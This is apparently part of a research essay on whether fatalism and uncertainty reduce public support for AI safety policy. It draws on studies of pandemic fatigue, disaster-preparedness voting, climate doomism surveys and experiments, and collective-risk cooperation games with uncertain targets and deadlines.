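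People with more pandemic fatigue reported taking fewer precautions. To test whether fatigue was a cause of this, Lilleholt and colleagues manipulated loss of motivation in an experiment with 1,584 people and found that it reduced their intention to comply. People who worried more about what the pandemic would do to them and to society were more fatigued, which suggests that people can be tired of a subject and still care about it. People who felt closer to the danger of the virus itself were less fatigued. Trust in institutions had a much stronger link to fatigue than either of these, and people with more trust were less fatigued.

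People relaxed burdensome precautions more than easy ones. *A longitudinal study of COVID-19 preventive behavior fatigue in Hong Kong* interviewed people in the first wave and again nine months later, when cases and deaths were higher. By then nearly everyone wore a mask in public, and handwashing had held up. But 41.7% had gone back to using public transport and visiting public places as much as they had before Covid.

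AI safety policy currently requires nothing so tiring of ordinary people, so behavioural fatigue is a poor guide to how they will respond to it. Information fatigue is more relevant. Years of warnings about advanced AI that has not arrived could wear people out, as daily coverage of the virus did. They might then stop following the subject while still telling pollsters that they want strict rules, so salience would fall before policy support did.

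A long emergency can also damage trust in the people managing it. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* followed people in four Western democracies. As they felt more burdened by the pandemic, they became less supportive of and satisfied with the political system, and more inclined to believe and share misinformation. There was no sign that they cared less about each other. If something similar happened with AI, people might still want protection but be less willing to accept it from their government.

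### Do voters reward preparation?

By the spring of 2020, people knew that the pandemic had arrived. Dangerous AI is more like a future pandemic or hurricane, because governments would have to spend money and pass laws before they knew when it would come. The most thorough debate about whether people favour such preparation concerns natural disasters.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US government spending on disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness before one. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. On that estimate, spending $100 million on flood defences would save the country about $1.5 billion but win the president's party no votes.

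This gives politicians a reason to neglect preparation even if no voter is fatalistic. Voters notice a relief cheque much more easily than a flood or an AI accident that didn't happen.

Later researchers have questioned whether voters care so little. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who conclude that people oppose spending on preparedness because they don't know about or misunderstand its advantages over relief. People in places prone to fires or hurricanes were not clearly more willing to pay for preparedness than people who had seen few disasters.

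The result about experience suggests that an AI accident may not produce good policy by itself. Engagious' August groups took future risks more seriously after hearing about the Hugging Face incident. But people who have lived through a disaster may simply want help recovering from the next one, particularly if relief is the only policy they have seen, so someone would still have to explain what prevention would achieve.

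In a 2022 study summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor argue that politicians have misjudged the public. Legislators typically assume that people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, and so miss a chance to win votes by funding preparedness.

Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. Healy and Malhotra studied votes, which depend on what people notice and how much it matters to them. Someone can favour preparedness in a survey, yet not know what the president spent on it and vote based on petrol prices. Public support for AI safety policy has the same weakness. Large majorities want safety rules, but hardly anyone names AI as the country's most important problem, so a politician who passes a good law may get little credit.

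Evidence from hurricanes may also overstate how willing the public is to prepare for rarer dangers. A coastal town sees enough storms to learn that sea walls work, but most people will live through only a few serious pandemics, and nobody has yet seen superintelligent AI. People have to judge these dangers partly by what they believe about how the world might end. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes new research that found such beliefs predict whether people want to prevent global hazards, including climate change and AI, or ignore them.

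People who tell a pollster that they expect the world to end soon respond differently depending on the kind of apocalypse they expect. Some expect a religious prophecy to come true, and others an environmental collapse. Someone who thinks God has fixed the date has little reason to fund a vaccine stockpile or an AI inspectorate, but someone who thinks people are causing the disaster can hope to stop them.

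## Does believing it is too late reduce support for climate policy?

Pollsters have asked about climate change for decades, so their surveys are a good way to check whether people who expect a disaster still want to prevent it. Climate fatalism, or doomism, is the belief that climate change is unstoppable and that nothing people do will make much difference. *The influence of fatalistic beliefs about climate change on behavioural change* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) distinguishes it from fatalism as a general outlook on life. For example, someone can think climate change is unstoppable and still believe that studying will help them pass an exam.

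### How many people think it is too late?

In May 2025, researchers at Yale and George Mason University asked 1,040 American adults whether they agreed that "it's already too late to do anything about global warming." *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025) reports that 16% agreed, 60% disagreed and 18% said they didn't know. Only 3% agreed strongly.

In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,126 US citizens which of several views on climate change came closest to their own. 9% said it is already too late to avoid the worst effects. The largest share, 40%, said people can still avoid them, but only by drastically changing the steps they take. *Climate Change poll results*, from an earlier YouGov poll, reports that a similar share, 11%, thought it was too late.

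Anyone who thinks it is too late to do anything about climate change must also think it is too late to avoid the worst effects, so the first statement should attract fewer people than the second, but it attracted nearly twice as many. The most likely reason is the question format. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, and 13 of the 16 points came from people who agreed only "somewhat". YouGov's respondents could choose a more hopeful statement instead. The true share of American fatalists is therefore probably closer to one in ten than one in six, and it is smaller still if only firm believers count.

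Far more people expect failure without thinking it certain. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 3,524 US adults, in which about six in ten thought that the United States and other countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects, and only a quarter thought they will. People who expect governments to do too little may well believe that those governments could succeed if they tried.

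People seem to tell the two beliefs apart. Researchers in Germany tested a questionnaire on 403 people, mostly students. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement was 4.06 with the statement that the climate crisis will never end because people won't change enough, and 1.86 with the statement that all measures are too little, too late.

### Fatalism, denial and fear

Unlike deniers, fatalists accept that there is a danger. In *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people*, researchers sorted people aged 50 and over in England into five groups by their answers about climate risk. They labelled 11.1% "risk-aware but fatalistic" and 5.8% dismissive, so in that age group fatalists outnumbered deniers by almost two to one. A pollster who only counted people opposed to climate policy might lump the two together, though each group would need a quite different message.

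Most people who are frightened of climate change are not fatalists. In YouGov's December poll, a quarter of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that climate change will cause human extinction, but only 9% chose "too late". So at least 16% of the public, or nearly two-thirds of those who thought extinction likely, did not choose the fatalistic answer.

People can also stop paying attention without losing hope or concern. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that in April 2026, 65% of Americans said global warming was at least somewhat important to them personally, about the same as a year earlier. But the share who hear about it in the media at least once a month has fallen from a peak of 57% to 39%, and 69% rarely or never discuss it with family and friends. Much of the drop in media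 exposure may be due to editors' choices about what to cover.

### Do fatalists want less done?

Mayer and Smith used two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries to examine whether people who think climate change is unstoppable are less likely to change their behaviour and less willing to pay to address the problem. They measured behaviour with one simple indicator instead of a list of specific actions, because households in some of the countries might skip solar panels only for lack of money.

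People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay, while people who thought it unstoppable were less likely. Mayer and Smith also report that fatalism moderates the effect of perceived risk, meaning that the strength of the link between seeing a danger and acting on it depends on whether a person thinks anything can stop the warming. With 50,000 people, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence of the relationship's direction than of its size. Mayer and Smith write that fatalism "reduces" the response to climate change, but their surveys can show only a correlation.

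The kind of pessimism people have matters a great deal. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes research by the social psychologist Brittany Bloodhart and her colleagues, who began by asking 674 Americans who believed global warming was happening what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce it. In that April 2013 survey, the most common answer about hope was that the respondent had none (17%). The most common doubts were that most people treat the problem as a low priority and that people are greedy.

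Bloodhart and her colleagues turned these answers into survey questions for another 1,310 Americans. They also asked how willing people were to contact officials or sign petitions, and whether they supported policies such as regulating carbon emissions.

| Type of belief | Example | Policy support and willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | People are becoming more aware and starting to act | Higher |
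| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | Higher |
| False hope | God or nature will solve the problem | Lower |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't affect the climate, because nobody can fight Mother Nature | Lower |

People who doubted their fellow citizens were more willing to act. Combining constructive hope with constructive doubt seemed to matter too, perhaps because someone who thinks the problem is solvable but sees that nobody is solving it has the clearest reason to write to a senator. However, Bloodhart pointed out to Undark that the research measured only what people said they would do.

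The fatalistic example in the table is a poor test of fatalism, though, because people who think warming is entirely natural would also agree that humans can't affect the climate. They are closer to deniers than to environmentalists who think it is too late to save the ice sheets, so we would expect them to oppose carbon rules. Part of the link between "fatalism" and low support may come from deniers who gave a fatalistic answer.

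People without hope can still take part in climate activism. When researchers interviewed dozens of people at a climate march, a common response was that they had no hope but had come out of a sense of duty. The researchers did not interview hopeless people who stayed at home, so this shows only that some people are both hopeless and active.

Between 2022 and 2026, the share of Democrats who told Pew that the world will not do enough about climate change rose from 51% to 69%. In 2026, 87% of Democrats also said the federal government was doing too little, and Pew attributes most of a recent rise in that answer to Democrats. At least 56% of Democrats must have held both views (69 + 87 − 100), or about four in five of the pessimists. If this kind of pessimism made people give up, we would expect Democrats to have become less interested in government action. Among all Americans, the share saying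 "too little" was 58% in 2022, 56% in 2023 and 60% in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

An obvious explanation is that the Trump administration withdrew from climate agreements and weakened emissions rules, which gave Democrats a reason to be gloomier and more dissatisfied. Saying the government does too little is also an easy way to complain. Still, these people look more like Senator Blumenthal, who expected no pause in AI development but still sought rules, than like people who have stopped caring.

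### Which efficacy beliefs matter?

Believing that government action wouldn't work may reduce support for climate policy, even if believing that governments won't act does not. Bostrom and colleagues tested this with 405 people from an online work platform and 1,820 from a panel that represents US adults. They measured how support for cutting carbon emissions to reduce global warming varied with scores on their four efficacy scales, adjusting for ideology, knowledge about climate change and how much harm people expected.

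Two of the four scales predicted support. One measured whether people thought action by governments and groups would have an effect, and the other whether they thought it would be easy to act themselves. The first result is unsurprising, but the second is more puzzling, since how easy someone finds it to drive less doesn't affect whether a national policy would work. Perhaps people who find such changes easy expect climate policy to be less of a burden on them.

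Bostrom and colleagues also found that people who expected more harm supported cutting emissions more, but only because they were more concerned. Among people with the same level of concern, those with more of the two kinds of efficacy still supported policy more. A voter who is only mildly worried might therefore back a measure because they believe it would work. These findings assume that efficacy comes before concern, an order that the researchers built into their model and that a single survey can't confirm.

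The evidence on activism is less clear. In the earlier research that Bostrom and colleagues reviewed, people who thought an action would be effective consistently intended to do more, but results for feeling able to act were mixed. Some researchers found that people's intentions depended on whether they thought a group could act, not on whether they thought they could act alone. Yet in a study of people already alarmed about climate change, believing that a group could act made no difference to what they did. Possibly almost everyone who is that alarmed has thought about joining a group, and activists differ from the rest in some other way, such as having free time or a friend who is going.

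### Arguments for delay

Fatalism is one of many reasons for not acting. In 2020 William Lamb and colleagues listed 12 arguments for doing little about climate change that don't deny it is happening, including that it is too late. *Beyond denial* (Rhodes and Kulin, 2026) surveyed 1,580 Americans in May 2024 using 48 statements based on these arguments. Beliefs in line with most of the arguments were widespread.

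The most common arguments were not always the most damaging. *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), the researchers' own account in DeSmog, reports that the argument most strongly tied to low support was that America needn't act while other countries, such as China, keep polluting. Only about a third of respondents agreed with it. Two other arguments were also tied to low support: that governments should offer incentives but never restrictions, and that climate policy is unfair to poorer people. The researchers did not single out the claim that it is too late.

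Some beliefs on Lamb's list were associated with higher support for climate policy. According to Kulin and Rhodes, most Americans expected technology to be central to solving climate change, and these people were more likely to support climate policies, perhaps because they want the government to pay for the technology.

The result about China seems to clash with Bloodhart's finding that respondents who thought most people were unwilling to act were more supportive, but the two beliefs have different implications. "Most people won't act" is a prediction that a person can respond to by pushing harder, while "Why should we act if China doesn't?" already implies a decision not to act.

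### A gloomy preamble to a climate law

All the evidence so far comes from comparing people who already had different beliefs. In a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,760 Americans, researchers instead tried to change how people saw the problem before asking them about the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which put $369 billion into fighting climate change.

Participants read a short description of the law, which covered rebates for electric cars and heat pumps, tax credits for rooftop solar panels, the leasing of 2 million acres of public land for oil and gas, and how the measures could help cut US emissions by 40% from 2005 levels by the end of the decade. One version added party cues by crediting President Biden and Democratic leaders in Congress. The researchers also wrote a preamble meant to sound fatalistic. They measured support with an index of four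 statements, after dropping a fifth whose double negative had probably confused people.

Independents who read the preamble supported the law less, but the researchers report no such drop among Democrats or Republicans. The party cues lowered support among Republicans and Independents.

However, the preamble wasn't really fatalistic, because it never said that it was too late. It called climate change the defining crisis of our time, listed disasters, hunger, conflict and terrorism among its effects, and described "a mass extinction of our own making". But its gloomiest claim about the future was that climate change "may soon outpace our ability to adapt", which leaves some time. The text then described a law that would cut emissions substantially. Readers therefore got a threat followed by a remedy, which is the recommended structure under the extended parallel process model.

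Independents may have supported the law less because they felt that the problem was too big for it. Or the preamble may have worked as another party cue, because it sounds like a speech by a Democrat, and Independents had also reacted badly to the version that named Biden. Democrats and Republicans probably had firmer opinions of the law to begin with.

A third possibility is that the result arose by chance. If the preamble had no effect on anyone, testing three party groups separately at the 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). That is a reason to want a second experiment before warning campaigners that gloomy messages lose them swing voters, though hardly a reason to dismiss the finding.

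Another group of researchers used a text that did say it was too late. They showed 1,115 Americans a climate appeal with an optimistic, pessimistic or fatalistic ending, and only the fatalistic one ruled out turning things around. Readers of all three endings were about equally likely to believe that their own actions influence the climate. Reading a few fatalistic sentences once evidently doesn't make people feel powerless, but the researchers didn't ask these readers about policy.

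### Which comes first, fatalism or opposition?

Fatalism may lower support for climate policy, or people who oppose climate policy may adopt fatalism to justify their opposition. Someone who dislikes petrol taxes but doesn't want to argue with scientists can say that it's too late anyway, which sounds respectable and doesn't require them to do anything.

The German researchers found a pattern that fits this second explanation. After testing their questionnaire with students, they revised it and gave it to 966 adults. Answers about nine of Lamb's 12 arguments formed a single group, although the researchers had expected four groups, with the fatalistic arguments in one of their own. People who agreed that it was too late also tended to agree that climate protection would hurt the economy and that other countries should go first, even though it wouldn't matter who went first if it really were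 too late. The researchers concluded that the nine arguments express a defensive attitude to ambitious climate policy. This pattern is hard to explain if most people who say "too late" are in despair.

The combined score for delay arguments accounted for about 32% of the variation in support for climate policies, but less than 1% of the variation in collective action such as protesting. Agreement with these arguments may predict what people tell pollsters fairly well but barely predict who joins a demonstration, which most people don't do whatever they believe.

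Experiments that strengthen people's belief that action works give some support to the first explanation, that such beliefs have effects of their own. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, ran one with about 6,000 people. Learning that the Inflation Reduction Act had passed barely strengthened the belief that governments respond to citizens (by 0.07 standard deviations) and had no effect on climate advocacy. Watching a short fictional story about campaigners, loosely based on how the law came about, strengthened the belief by 0.5 standard deviations. Viewers also looked up information about climate marches 54% more and gave 19% more to lobbying organisations.

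These are relative increases, so the absolute changes may be small. The story may also have worked by stirring emotions, as Page and colleagues recognise. But they measured donations, which cost people money, and the result suggests that some people were inactive partly because they thought nobody in government was listening. Showing that fatalism reduces support for policy would take an experiment that makes people more fatalistic. Researchers writing in Scientific American report that doom-laden messages made people share more about climate change but had no effect on their support for policies.

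Two newer experiments address the question more directly, but neither has published results. In *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) planned to survey 10,000 Americans and show some of them climate scientists' projections. One group would read only about the effects of climate change, and another would also read projections of economic and population growth. The researchers would ask about support for mild policies, such as labelling and moderate carbon taxes, and drastic ones, such as fossil fuel bans. Participants would also choose between keeping a cash bonus and using it to reduce emissions.

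Bilén and colleagues predicted that people who also read about growth would become more supportive of mild policies but less supportive of drastic ones. If they are right, some Americans favour drastic measures because they expect a worse future than scientists do, and campaigners who corrected that belief would lose some of their most committed supporters. The groups that test this prediction have 3,000 people each, enough to detect a difference of about 3.6 percentage points. The study's listed end date is January 2027.

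The other experiment, *Wired to fail*, tests whether explaining climate inaction makes it worse. Psychologists and journalists often say that evolution left humans unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. In spring 2026, participants were to read one of three texts (that explanation, an account of successful climate campaigns, or something unrelated) and then answer questions about fatalism, collective efficacy and policy support. The concern is similar to Newell's worry that describing the public as indifferent could discourage people who do care.

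It is plausible that fatalism causes opposition to climate policy, but the evidence so far is weak. Fatalists are less supportive, though some of them deny climate change and others probably oppose regulation and use fatalism as an excuse. A survey that followed the same people for several years could help to distinguish despair from excuse-making, because people in despair should become fatalistic before their support falls, while people looking for an excuse should become fatalistic afterwards.

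### Harm by degrees and harm all at once

One argument against climate fatalism may not apply to AI. Warming comes by degrees, so a world that misses its target still benefits from every further ton of carbon it doesn't emit. *I have no future* (2025) makes this argument against doomism, which it treats as a misunderstanding of the science. If damage equals the square of the warming, as in the earlier example, holding warming at two degrees instead of three avoids 5 units of damage (9 − 4), while holding it at three instead of four avoids 7 (16 − 9). Under that assumption, preventing the next degree of warming is more valuable after the world has missed its target.

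Unlike climate damage, some AI dangers, such as extinction, do not come in degrees. If one company builds an uncontrollable system, it may matter little that a treaty restrained nine others. A person who says half-measures are useless is wrong about the climate but might be right about a particular AI safeguard.

Partial success can still matter when the harm is all or nothing, because it makes the harm less likely. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 8% would be an enormous achievement. But nobody could observe that change, whereas climate campaigners can point to falling emissions or a new wind farm.

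Many AI harms vary in scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought smaller AI disasters much more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity, and rules that prevent half of the smaller ones would be well worth having. Talking only about extinction may therefore encourage fatalism that talking about fraud, accidents and cyberattacks would not.

Uncertain timing makes fatalism harder to justify about AI than about climate change. A climate fatalist can point to warming that has already happened, while an AI fatalist has to be confident about a forecast.

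An agree-or-disagree question about whether it is too late would probably exaggerate fatalism about AI, as such questions seem to have done for climate change. The finding about China is also relevant to AI, because anyone who would rather not limit American AI companies can make the same argument.

If people come to see AI as all or nothing, fatalism should appear first in their opinions of modest measures. They might back an international ban but be indifferent to incident reports, which can't prevent extinction by themselves. Engagious' July groups showed no sign of this and supported incident reports too.

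## Do groups cooperate less when they do not know when or where disaster strikes?

People who ask why America should limit AI when China won't are worried about what others will do. Surveys are a poor way to study that worry, because a respondent's answer has no consequences for them or anyone else. Economists instead use games played for real money, in which players can pay to prevent a disaster that would hit all of them, but only if enough of the others pay too. Researchers can vary what the players know, such as how much money is needed or how much time they have.

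### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known version of this game in 2008, with climate change in mind. Six players each get €40. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, then sees what each of the others paid. If the account holds at least €120 after the tenth round, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a probability the researchers announce beforehand.

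A fair share of the target is €20, so a player who pays it in a successful group keeps the other €20. If the risk of loss is 90%, a player who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €4 on average (10% of €40), a fifth of that amount. If the risk is only 10%, that player keeps €36 on average, so paying for safety leaves a player worse off. The two outcomes are equal at a risk of 50%.

Even at 90%, each player would like the other five to cover the cost, and each has reason to fear paying for nothing. If all six pay €18, the group is €12 short and each keeps €2.20 on average, which is less than if nobody had paid. A player who is sure that the group will fail should therefore stop paying at once, and if everyone is sure of it, the group will fail. This resembles the sensible kind of giving up in the Covid-19 model, except that here players give up because they expect the others not to pay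 enough.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) reports that Milinski's groups paid more when the risk was high, but most missed the target, many of them narrowly. The players knew exactly how much they needed and when the game would end, but they couldn't make promises to each other.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players make promises and varied what they knew about the target. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. The students each proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, neither of them binding, and then bought chips once.

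In ten groups, members knew that they would each lose €15 unless their group bought at least 150 chips. Eight of these groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, one member broke a pledge. In another ten groups, members knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten of these groups avoided the loss.

When the target itself could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Nine groups out of ten bought fewer than 100, which made disaster certain. The tenth bought 107, which cut the chance of disaster to 93%, but the randomly drawn target was higher and the group lost the money anyway. The average group bought 77 chips, about half as many as the groups that knew the target. Yet these students had proposed higher totals than the others (166 chips on average, against 152), so they evidently understood that uncertainty called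 for more chips.

Cooperation collapses because, when the target is uncertain, one more chip is worth less to its buyer than it costs. Suppose first that the target is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15. A player who buys 14 saves €1 and loses €15, so each player does better to keep the promise. Now suppose that the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer (1% of €15). The buyer also gets the 5 cents that every chip pays, so a chip that costs €1 returns 20 cents. All ten players gain 20 cents from it, so it is worth €2 to the group. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player does better by not buying.

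In general, if the target lies somewhere in a range *R* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying for oneself when

0.05 + 15/*R* ≥ 1

which means that *R* can be no more than about 15.8. People should cooperate if the range is narrower than that and stop if it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 100 students for each of five ranges, all centred on 150.

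| Target (chips) | Width of range | Theory predicts | Groups that made sure of safety | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Cooperation | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | Cooperation | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | Collapse | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | Collapse | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | Collapse | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for 150 and for 100–200 are identical to those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups, and only the three rows between them are new. Those rows fit the theory well. The six groups in the 145–155 row that didn't guarantee their safety all had at least a 30% chance of it, but no group with a range of 140–160 escaped disaster. Honesty declined more gradually, with pledges becoming less reliable each time the range widened, perhaps because players increasingly used them to encourage others rather than to announce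 what they would do.

### Does an uncertain limit do any good?

People who know that there is a limit somewhere still pay more than people who face no limit. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, groups that earned only the 5 cents per chip, with no disaster to avoid, bought 49 chips on average. Groups with an uncertain target bought 77, and groups with a known target bought 151. A purely selfish player would buy nothing with no disaster or an uncertain target, so the prospect of disaster did lead people to buy more.

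The chips didn't make the groups any safer, because a group that buys 77 when the target is at least 100 is as certain to lose as one that buys none. Partial measures might fail in the same way against AI dangers that are all-or-nothing.

Barrett and Dannenberg also asked the students to explain their decisions. The researchers classed 30% of the answers from students with an uncertain target as resignation or distrust, compared with none from those with a known target. This is about the closest the games come to measuring fatalism, but the category combines giving up with suspecting others, and 20% of the students who faced no disaster also gave such answers. With 100 students in each condition, the ten-point difference between the uncertain-target and no-disaster groups could easily be chance. The evidence on trust is clearer. When asked whether they had trusted the others to pay what they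 pledged, 41% of those with an uncertain target answered "not at all", compared with 2% of those with a known one.

### Can an early warning rescue a group?

If a wide range makes people stop paying, scientists might restore cooperation by narrowing it. Climate researchers hope to find signs that a tipping point, a level of warming that sets off abrupt change, is near. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested how such signs might affect cooperation among 240 people at an Australian university.

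Their game was close to Milinski's, with groups of six playing ten rounds and each player starting with $40. If a group missed the target, its players lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. At the start of the sixth round, some of the groups that didn't know the target unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

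| What groups knew about the target | Average paid by a group | Average chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 from round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 from round 6 | $124 | 61% |

The broader warning did not help. The precise one made groups pay significantly more in the second half of the game. Their chance of safety rose from 42% to 61%, but with ten groups in each condition, that rise could be random variation.

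Groups given the precise warning could have eliminated the risk of disaster for $132, or $22 each. Only two of the ten paid that much. Most aimed for the middle of the range, at about $20 each, which leaves roughly even odds of disaster. Uncertainty may be a good argument for precaution, but most groups did not pay the extra $2 each that would have made them safe.

Uncertainty did less damage here than in Magdeburg, where the chance of safety was close to zero. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest this is because repeated rounds let players see whether others are paying. The range of possible targets also matters. When the target can be anywhere from $0 to $240, every dollar raises the chance of safety a little, so $101 gives a 42% chance (101 ÷ 240). In Magdeburg, the first 100 chips did not raise the chance at all.

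*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a much larger experiment by the same team, Hurlstone, White and Newell, with 750 people in groups of five. They found no sign that uncertainty reduced payments when the target averaged half of the group's money (50–150 tokens, compared with a certain 100). When the target averaged three-quarters of the money, groups that faced a range of 100–200 paid less than groups that knew the target was 150. This is better evidence than the earlier experiments offer, because there were 25 groups in each condition instead of ten. It suggests that people can cope with not knowing how much is enough when the likely amount is modest.

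Some groups in this experiment began with a target range of 50–150 and learned halfway that the target was much higher than they had thought, at 135–165 or 145–155. They responded by contributing far more than groups that got no warning. But overall they contributed no more than groups that had faced 100–200 from the beginning, and Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that such warnings may not be enough to keep groups from crossing the newly revealed limit. Part of the reason is that five players who can contribute at most four tokens each per round can raise only 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group with fewer than 45 tokens in the account at half-time could not reach even 145.

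### When nobody knows how long they have

The games closest to AI timelines are those in which players know the target but not the deadline. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested this with students in Brussels, using Milinski's rules, a 90% risk of loss and no mention of the climate. Twelve groups of six knew that the game would last ten rounds. For 14 groups, a virtual die gave the game a one-in-three chance of ending after the eighth round and after each later round. For another 15 groups, the chance was one in five, starting after the sixth round. Everyone knew that the average length was ten rounds.

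Because the game lasted ten rounds only on average, groups that wanted to be safe had to pay early. A group paying 12 units every round would reach 120 only in the tenth round, and the game would end before then 56% of the time under the milder uncertainty (1 − (2/3)²) and 59% of the time under the greater (1 − 0.8⁴).

Groups paid more in the first five rounds when the ending was more uncertain, whether or not they went on to reach the target. Eight of the 12 groups with a known ending reached the target. Groups with the milder uncertainty did about as well, and groups with the greater uncertainty did worse. The difference is hard to judge with so few groups, and in the computer model that Fernández Domingos and colleagues built to explain their results, success hardly varied with uncertainty about timing.

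Players' behaviour towards each other changed more clearly. When the ending was known, how much players paid had little to do with what others had just paid. When it was unknown, members of successful groups paid more after a round in which the others had been generous and less after one in which they hadn't. This may have made these groups succeed, or it may just be easier to reciprocate in a group that is doing well.

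Contributions also became more unequal. Under uncertainty, fewer players in successful groups contributed exactly their fair share of 20, and more contributed above or below it. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that some people prepare for an early ending and others gamble on a late one. If voters split this way over AI timelines, average support in polls could stay the same while some people became more determined and others lost interest.

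### Is it best to act immediately?

Computer simulations give a reason to expect earlier payment when the timing of a disaster is uncertain. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated populations in which higher-earning strategies spread. When the deadline was known and the risk was high, the winning strategy was to pay nothing in the first half of the game and the full fair share in the second. Players who waited to see what was needed did better than those who paid early.

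Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, then let the loss strike at other times. Each payment lowered the risk in that round and every later one, but couldn't bring back money already lost. Waiting worked only if players knew when the loss would come and could remove the risk completely. If losses could strike in any round, or repeatedly, the successful strategy was to pay a substantial amount in the first round.

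The paper's title slightly overstates the simulation results. Players paid about as much in total when a single loss could strike in a random round as when it always struck in the last one. The uncertainty mainly changed when they paid. The simulations also mostly involved pairs of players and at most four rounds, and simulated players can't despair. The simulations show which strategies would be profitable, but people may not follow them. Even with a known deadline, the students in Brussels paid at a fairly steady pace, with a slight dip after halfway, whereas the simulated players waited.

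Another experiment with real people supports the view that an unknown date needn't make them give up. In *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025), 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each round had a fixed chance that the computer would check the group's payments, and a group that had paid less than 60 of its 80 units lost everything it had earned so far. These groups paid 27% more than groups that faced no disasters, and their payments rose over time while the others' fell. Whether the chance of a check was 10% or 40% a round made no significant difference.

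But the study compared disasters at unknown times with no disasters, so it doesn't show that an unknown date leads to more cooperation than a known one. Its most surprising result was that people contributed more when the target could be anywhere from 50 to 70 units than when it was fixed at 60, and groups moved towards 70, the safe end of the range.

The same reasoning can explain both this result and the seemingly opposite one in Magdeburg. Paying one more unit cost a player 0.6 units, because 0.4 came back as a share of the group's earnings. With a 40% chance of a check and 21 possible targets, it also cut the chance of losing everything by about 1.9 percentage points. That reduction is worth more than 0.6 units to anyone who has saved more than about 32 units, which takes roughly two rounds. A moderately uncertain limit can therefore encourage precaution when people have a lot to lose.

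### Paying more and paying sooner

These experiments suggest that people face different problems when they are unsure how large a task is than when they are unsure of its deadline. In the Magdeburg game, a group that wanted to be safe had to buy 200 chips instead of 150, and each extra chip cost its buyer more than it was worth to them. In the Brussels game, a group that wanted to be safe still needed only 120 units, but had to pay them within six rounds instead of ten, at 20 a round. Each player's fair share was the same, but players took on the added risk of paying before they saw whether the others would.

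AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. The deadline is uncertain, which on this evidence should lead some people to act earlier and some of those to resent others who do nothing. Nobody knows how much caution is enough either, or how capable a system can become before its makers lose control of it. A company deciding whether to train a slightly more powerful model is in much the same position as a student deciding whether to buy one more chip. The company gets the profit, while everyone shares the small added risk.

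The comparison is loose because the games differ in more than the type of uncertainty. The students in Magdeburg decided once and exchanged pledges, while those in Brussels decided about ten times without pledges. Nobody has yet varied the deadline and the target separately within the same game and included a condition where both are known. Part of the difference might therefore come from the repeated rounds, which also reduced the effect of an uncertain target in Australia.

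### From players to voters

The rules of these games guarantee that a group that pays enough is safe, so players cannot hold the most thorough kind of fatalism, the belief that nothing would help. The games test whether people trust each other to do their part. In the AI debate, that is closer to the doubt about China than to doubts about whether safety rules would work.

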